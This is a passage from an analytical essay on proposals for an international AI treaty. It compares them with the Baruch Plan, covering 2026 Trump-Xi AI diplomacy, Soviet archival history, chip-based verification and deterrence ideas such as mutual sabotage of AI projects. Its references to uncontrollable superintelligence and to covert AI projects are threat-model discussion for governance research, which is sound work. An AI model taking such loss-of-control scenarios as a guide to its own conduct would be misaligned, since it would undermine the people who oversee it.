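Another commenter liked the idea but asked why a group that seemed odd and poorly connected should carry it out. Guerreschi pointed to his wealthy upbringing in Italy, second place in a national golf championship, and years spent in the social circles of Miami Beach and Sardinia's Emerald Coast. He also said that a tour of the United States in October 2025 produced more than 85 meetings, when he had expected 15 to 20. Twenty-three of them were with policy officials at AI laboratories. That is impressive for a group that spends about $7,500 a month, but meeting outside advocates is part of a policy official's job, and few of the 85 meetings were with people close to Trump.

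The campaign's later results fit that reading. Around the new year, Guerreschi hoped that three or four influential figures would pitch the treaty to Trump privately in March or April. In May the coalition published an open letter to Trump. It held its first roundtable in Washington in September, then turned the programme into private consultations. By autumn Guerreschi reported "working channels" to four of twelve power brokers, but he did not define the term. He did not report that any of the twelve had taken the treaty to Trump. He was seeking $30,000 to continue for another 90 days.

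### Trump and Xi in 2026

Guerreschi was right that 2026 would bring an unusual number of meetings between Trump and Xi. They met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. They expect to meet again in Miami in December, according to Ng (2026) in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

A treaty also had some support on the American right. Before the September visit, the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Tech insiders are building bunkers* urged Trump to secure a strong international agreement with Xi. The America First Policy Institute's *President Trump's AI Leadership is winning support* cites a poll in which 77% of respondents favoured a deal with China to keep terrorists from using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Guerreschi quotes the same percentage for a strong AI treaty, but the deal in this poll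 is much narrower.

The presidents' agreement was also narrow. In September they set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. The two governments also agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it, although the proposed treaty is meant to prevent superintelligence.

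Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He added that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. These agreements count against the commenter's prediction that Trump would keep rejecting cooperation, but none of them limits what either country may build.

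Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that AI was almost completely good but had some bad elements that needed careful management. He then ruled out regulation, but news agencies report his words differently. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that he opposed "any form of robust regulation". Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), in Turkish, and Europa Press' *Trump rechaza cualquier "regulación globalista" sobre la IA* (2026), in Spanish, give the phrase as "globalist regulation". Two agencies are unlikely to have misheard the same word, so he probably said "globalist". That is worse for Guerreschi, because a president who disliked robust rules at home could still sign a treaty, but a powerful world body for AI would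 clearly be globalist regulation.

Guerreschi's claim that Trump is the bottleneck also assumes that Xi would follow him into a treaty. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi, in Shenzhen, called for closer coordination on AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control, but this falls short of offering to let inspectors into Chinese laboratories.

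China may also want something in return. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, recalls that at the first official talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, the Americans sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent diplomats who wanted the United States to lift its chip export controls. He thinks Washington should refuse to trade chips for safety, and calls a grand bargain "neither realistic nor desirable". He would start with talks on how to test models for extreme risks. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) went a little further and proposed that the September dialogue explore slowing frontier development.

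Washington has since moved further from a trade over chips. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. The presidents already have import duties and the future of a tariff truce to settle at their December meeting in Miami.

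## What historians and AI governance researchers object to

Most researchers who criticise comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons are objecting to the analogy in general, not responding to Guerreschi, so their objections count against him only where he relies on it. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and cites nothing by him.

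### Procedure or conflicting interests

Guerreschi thinks the Baruch Plan failed because of how its makers sought consent. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had several causes and removing one of them would not have prevented it. They conclude that by mid-1946, around the time Baruch gave his speech, the American government had given up whatever hope it had in international control and was negotiating for propaganda. The Soviet government also wanted propaganda, along with information about the American programme.

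In their view, clearer and better informed policymaking would probably not have helped. Control had to come in stages, and any order gives one side an advantage. Inspectors also had to see enough to rule out a secret bomb programme, but anyone who saw that much of the Soviet Union would know which sites to attack.

Many American officials didn't want to give up the bomb. The United States was shrinking its army, and the bomb seemed the best way to deter a Soviet invasion of Europe. They also expected to stay ahead for years. In 1948, a year before the first Soviet atomic test, General Groves compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile.

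Historians of the Soviet side are at least as pessimistic. David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (Wilson Center, 2020) examines cables from Stalin's personal files. Stalin had launched a crash programme in August 1945 to build an atomic bomb, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. Another Wilson Center article dates the start of a smaller Soviet project to September 1942.

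The cables also help explain why the Soviet Union came to offer inspection. In October 1946 Dmitry Skobeltsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, warned that the Soviet position was weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. On 7 November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, told Stalin that the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals because they left out international control. He suggested adding permanent inspection bodies under the Security Council, and Stalin agreed two days later. So the Soviet Union offered inspection at least partly to look reasonable. Holloway doubts that either man thought an agreement possible, or even wanted one. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. Though late, this recollection fits the date of the crash programme.

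Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko reach a similar conclusion in their 2008 book *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War*, according to a 2009 review in Times Higher Education. They argue that trusting Moscow with such a scheme would have been "political suicide" for Truman once the public knew about Soviet atomic spies and, above all, that neither government could accept even a 1% chance that the other would cheat. According to a summary of the book from the Rising Powers Initiative, cooperation also had to be total, because half measures would protect no one.

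The superpowers later signed many limited treaties, starting with a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963. By then each had so many bombs that a few hidden ones would have changed little. The 1946 Baruch Plan aimed for no country to have any, so a few hidden bombs could have been decisive. If a single secret project could build superintelligence, a ban on it would be closer to the 1946 plan in this respect.

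The essay *Sharing the Atom Bomb*, which a blog reposted in 2020, is more hopeful. It argues that the United States and the Soviet Union "might well have reached an agreement" to check the spread of nuclear weapons if Washington had followed the approach that Acheson and Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, favoured. Stimson had regarded the bomb as an American "master card", but changed his mind after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In September 1945 he advised Truman to approach Moscow directly. He thought the Soviets would not take seriously a proposal from a large group of nations that included many small ones.

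If Stimson was right, procedure did matter, but the procedure he proposed was nearly the opposite of Guerreschi's constituent assembly. It looks more like Guerreschi's later plan, in which Trump and Xi go first. If Holloway, Craig and Radchenko are right, Stimson's approach would have failed too, because Stalin had already decided to build a bomb.

Baruch did make one avoidable mistake. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought his fight to remove the Security Council veto on punishing violators was pointless, because if a country broke the treaty, the others could respond without the Council, even by going to war. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Baruch had told the American public so often that the veto mattered that he had little room to compromise. But correcting this mistake about the treaty's terms would not have stopped Stalin's programme.

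Zaidi and Dafoe can imagine the Baruch Plan succeeding only in very different circumstances, such as if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945 or if the United States and the Soviet Union had been equally strong. They also warn that 1946 is a single case that one large shock might have changed, so they put more weight on how people behaved along the way than on the outcome. The plan's failure doesn't prove that such plans always fail, but it also doesn't give Guerreschi proof that a better procedure would work.

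Guerreschi's best reply is probably that the rival countries' interests are different this time. A country can control its bombs but might not be able to control a superintelligence, so winning the race could be as bad as losing it. Stalin had no comparable reason to fear his own bomb. If Washington and Beijing both saw this risk, they would have much less reason to cheat on an agreement.

It isn't clear that the two governments fear AI as much as governments once feared nuclear war. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) attributes states' acceptance of intrusive nuclear inspections to a strong belief that nuclear war was an unacceptable risk. The paper assumes that governments signing an AI treaty would take its risks as seriously as governments took nuclear war in the 1960s. Part of its evidence is a 2023 statement signed by leading figures in AI from both countries, but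 the signatories don't control either government. The paper also argues that states willing to negotiate limits would probably take the risks this seriously. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain how states would become willing to negotiate.

### Whether a rival would see the plan as fair

Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, stress fairness in their 2025 report *Insights from Nuclear History for AI Governance*. In Hatz's summary, they conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. They think rivals will likewise object to any AI treaty that preserves one country's lead.

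Soviet officials' statements at the time are consistent with this. Molotov told the General Assembly in October 1946 that the plan was a device for keeping the American monopoly. Skobeltsyn expected any international controlling body to be American in practice.

Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce, made a similar complaint. He wrote that the Soviet Union's only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its atomic research and of its uranium. Under the plan, it would have had to disclose information about both at the start, while the United States kept its bombs and could still withdraw.

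Boudreaux and colleagues contrast this with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which let five countries keep nuclear weapons while the other members promised not to acquire any. They argue that the treaty became possible only once the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other and both wanted to stop the weapons spreading. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes an American forecast that eight more countries might have the bomb by 1973. Serious negotiations began in Geneva in 1965, twenty years after Hiroshima. In RWTH Aachen's *Can Nuclear History Serve as a Laboratory*, the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich therefore calls it too simple to say that the shock of the bombings convinced leaders to stop proliferation.

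For China, much would depend on where a treaty set its limits. A freeze at today's level would leave American companies ahead and Chinese companies short of advanced chips, and China could reasonably see it as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan. A shared limit somewhat above today's level would be easier to accept, because China could catch up while the United States waited. The order of inspections matters too, because if only China had to declare its computing power at the start, it would be in the position Wallace described.

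American officials have given China reasons for suspicion. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026) describes the United States as publicly committed to winning an AI race, and notes that Vance told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. That July, China's premier proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. A treaty that Trump visibly led might be more acceptable to China if it included part of that proposal.

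The two countries are at least closer to equal than the rivals of 1946 were. Both have advanced AI companies, so both could open their data centres to inspectors on the same day. But Boudreaux and colleagues think a broad agreement is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of "AI stability" and see a benefit in restraint. A common fear of losing control of AI might bring this about, though that danger would be harder to demonstrate than the danger of a nuclear missile.

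The Non-Proliferation Treaty counts against Guerreschi's argument from January 2025 that states would refuse to obey strict rules they had not helped define. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the treaty in 1967. Other governments won some changes, and nearly every country eventually joined, although France and China waited until 1992.

In return for giving up nuclear weapons, the Non-Proliferation Treaty promised states access to peaceful nuclear technology and, less convincingly, eventual disarmament by the five recognized nuclear powers. Most of these states had no plans to build nuclear weapons, whereas an AI treaty might restrict something they want for their economies.

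In *Silicon Sovereigns*, Chesterman (2025) cites a United Nations finding that seven rich countries belonged to all the prominent international AI initiatives it examined, while more than a hundred countries belonged to none. He adds that many people in developing countries worry more about missing the benefits of AI than about its misuse. Guerreschi's proposed laboratory, which would pay dividends to member states, would address that worry better than a deal between Trump and Xi that only set limits on AI.

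### How AI differs from the bomb

In 1946 governments controlled and funded nuclear technology, whereas companies now develop most advanced AI. Chesterman notes that industry released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford University's AI index tracked in 2022. He also thinks organisations like the United Nations are poorly suited to dealing directly with companies. A treaty is still possible, since governments can license and inspect companies, but the international ownership proposed in 1946 would be much more expensive for AI because the new body would have to buy or displace some very valuable firms.

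Klyman and Piliero (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024) think the differences between AI and nuclear technology outweigh the similarities. AI development is much harder to contain because it is spread across tens of firms and countries, so they would focus on norms for responsible behaviour. Their argument is stronger for AI in general than for the most advanced systems, which a few companies in the United States and China build.

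AI is also already useful, while atomic energy in 1946 was not yet useful in the same way. The Atomic Development Authority would have taken over an industry with little economic value, and few people would have noticed the loss. Companies around the world already use AI, often the same models that might be dangerous. Even a treaty that covered only the most advanced training would have to separate allowed work from restricted work within an existing industry.

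Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the strategic value of nuclear weapons levels off. Once a country can survive an attack and still destroy the attacker, more bombs add little, so it can agree to a limit without giving up much. They don't see the value of AI levelling off in this way, because every improvement might bring more military and economic power. A government that stopped improving its AI would therefore give up more each year.

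This difference matters less for the Baruch Plan than for the later treaties. Nobody had reached the plateau in 1946, and the superpowers went far past any reasonable plateau before agreeing to limits. Their combined arsenals grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959. For AI, the danger of losing control might give governments a reason to stop even without a plateau, but only if they agree on roughly where that danger begins.

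Chesterman is also sceptical about the politics. He argued for an international AI agency in 2021, but by 2025 he saw no appetite for anything nearly as elaborate as the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. In the Global Digital Compact, adopted in 2024, UN members asked only for a proposal for an office to coordinate the UN's own work on AI.

Some differences favour an agreement today. The great powers and their publics know more about each other than they did in 1946. In 2021, Zaidi and Dafoe also thought the great powers' interests were less opposed, but that judgement looks weaker now that the United States openly describes AI as a race. Still, Stalin refused to admit any foreign inspectors, while China has accepted inspections of its chemical industry under the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997.

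### Whether chips can play the part of uranium

Advanced chips, which Bengio suggested controlling, are the obvious counterpart to uranium in the 1946 plan. Companies need huge numbers of them to train the most capable models. Hatz cites a 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues, who argue that chips give governments more leverage than data or algorithms do, because chips are physical objects with a concentrated supply chain. She also cites Mauricio Baker, who thinks inspectors could reduce the difficulty of verifying an AI treaty to a level they have handled with nuclear weapons, if they focused on chips and someone developed the methods in advance.

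Counting chips might also ease the conflict between inspection and security, because an inspector who counts the machines in a data centre learns less than one who reads the code. The locations of large data centres are also rarely secret, unlike those of Soviet reactors. But a count doesn't show what the machines are doing, which inspectors would have to find out if a treaty banned only some kinds of training.

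Sastry and colleagues concede that the comparison has limits. Chips are not radioactive, so hidden chips are harder to detect than hidden nuclear material. Unlike any nuclear technology, a finished AI model is a file that people can copy, so a thief can run it wherever they have enough chips. Controls on chips would still restrict how many copies could run at once, which matters if the danger comes from large numbers of AI systems working together.

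The computing power needed to train a model also falls as methods improve. If it fell by two thirds a year, a training run that takes 100,000 chips now would take about 11,000 in two years and about 1,200 in four. Physics sets a minimum for the amount of uranium in a bomb, but nobody knows of a comparable minimum for chips. Inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller sites, or the treaty would have to restrict research into better methods, which is much harder to observe.

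Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, doubt that chips will remain a constraint and stress how easily software spreads. They prefer separate rules for each sector that uses AI. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, thinks nuclear-style governance may suit AI that poses serious risks, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor.

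Training the most advanced models fits that description today, but running a copied model on little computing power does not. Controlling chips can therefore serve some of the purpose of controlling uranium for a while, mainly against large new projects. This gives Guerreschi a reason to want a treaty soon, but the treaty would need other controls as training came to require less computing power.

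### How close an analogy has to be

Hatz thinks critics who list differences between AI and nuclear weapons often miss what people use the analogy for. She finds three uses that don't require the two to be very similar. People borrow concepts from nuclear history, as Hendrycks and colleagues did when they adapted mutually assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rivals deter each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects. People also draw warnings from that history, and they use it to make radical proposals easier to discuss, because governments once took similar ones seriously.

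The differences between nuclear technology and AI can make the Baruch Plan more useful as a warning. If inspections worked for uranium but would fail for software, designers of an AI treaty learn they need something physical to inspect. Researchers came to focus on chips through roughly this reasoning.

Guerreschi can reasonably use 1946 to show that a government can propose something radical. Emery-Xu and colleagues, whom Hatz also reviews, similarly revive the idea of international control. The analogy between 1946 and AI has to be closer when Guerreschi borrows the Authority's powers for his own agencies, and closer still when he infers from one failure that a different procedure would succeed.

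Researchers still disagree about whether the analogy helps. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls nuclear policy a "satisfactory template" for controlling military AI. But its examples are later treaties between Washington and Moscow, including one on missile defences and one on intermediate-range missiles, both of which the United States has since withdrawn from. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (September 2026), Gibbons warned that nuclear analogies were misdirecting AI policy. Hatz notes that the research has moved from the 1940s towards later treaties and inspections as AI has advanced.

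In Plan A, a scenario in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), Larsen, Dean and colleagues would delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. This openness is almost the reverse of the monopoly on research into atomic explosives that the Baruch Plan would have given its Authority. It largely answers the complaint about locking in an American lead, but it would also give a secret project all the published research to build on.

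For enforcement, Plan A relies on "mutually assured compute destruction", a version of nuclear deterrence that threatens computing power instead of cities. This is closer to the "strategic balance" of the Acheson-Lilienthal Report than to Baruch's penalties. Such deterrence works only against computers the other side can find, and the project addresses covert AI projects in a separate supplement.
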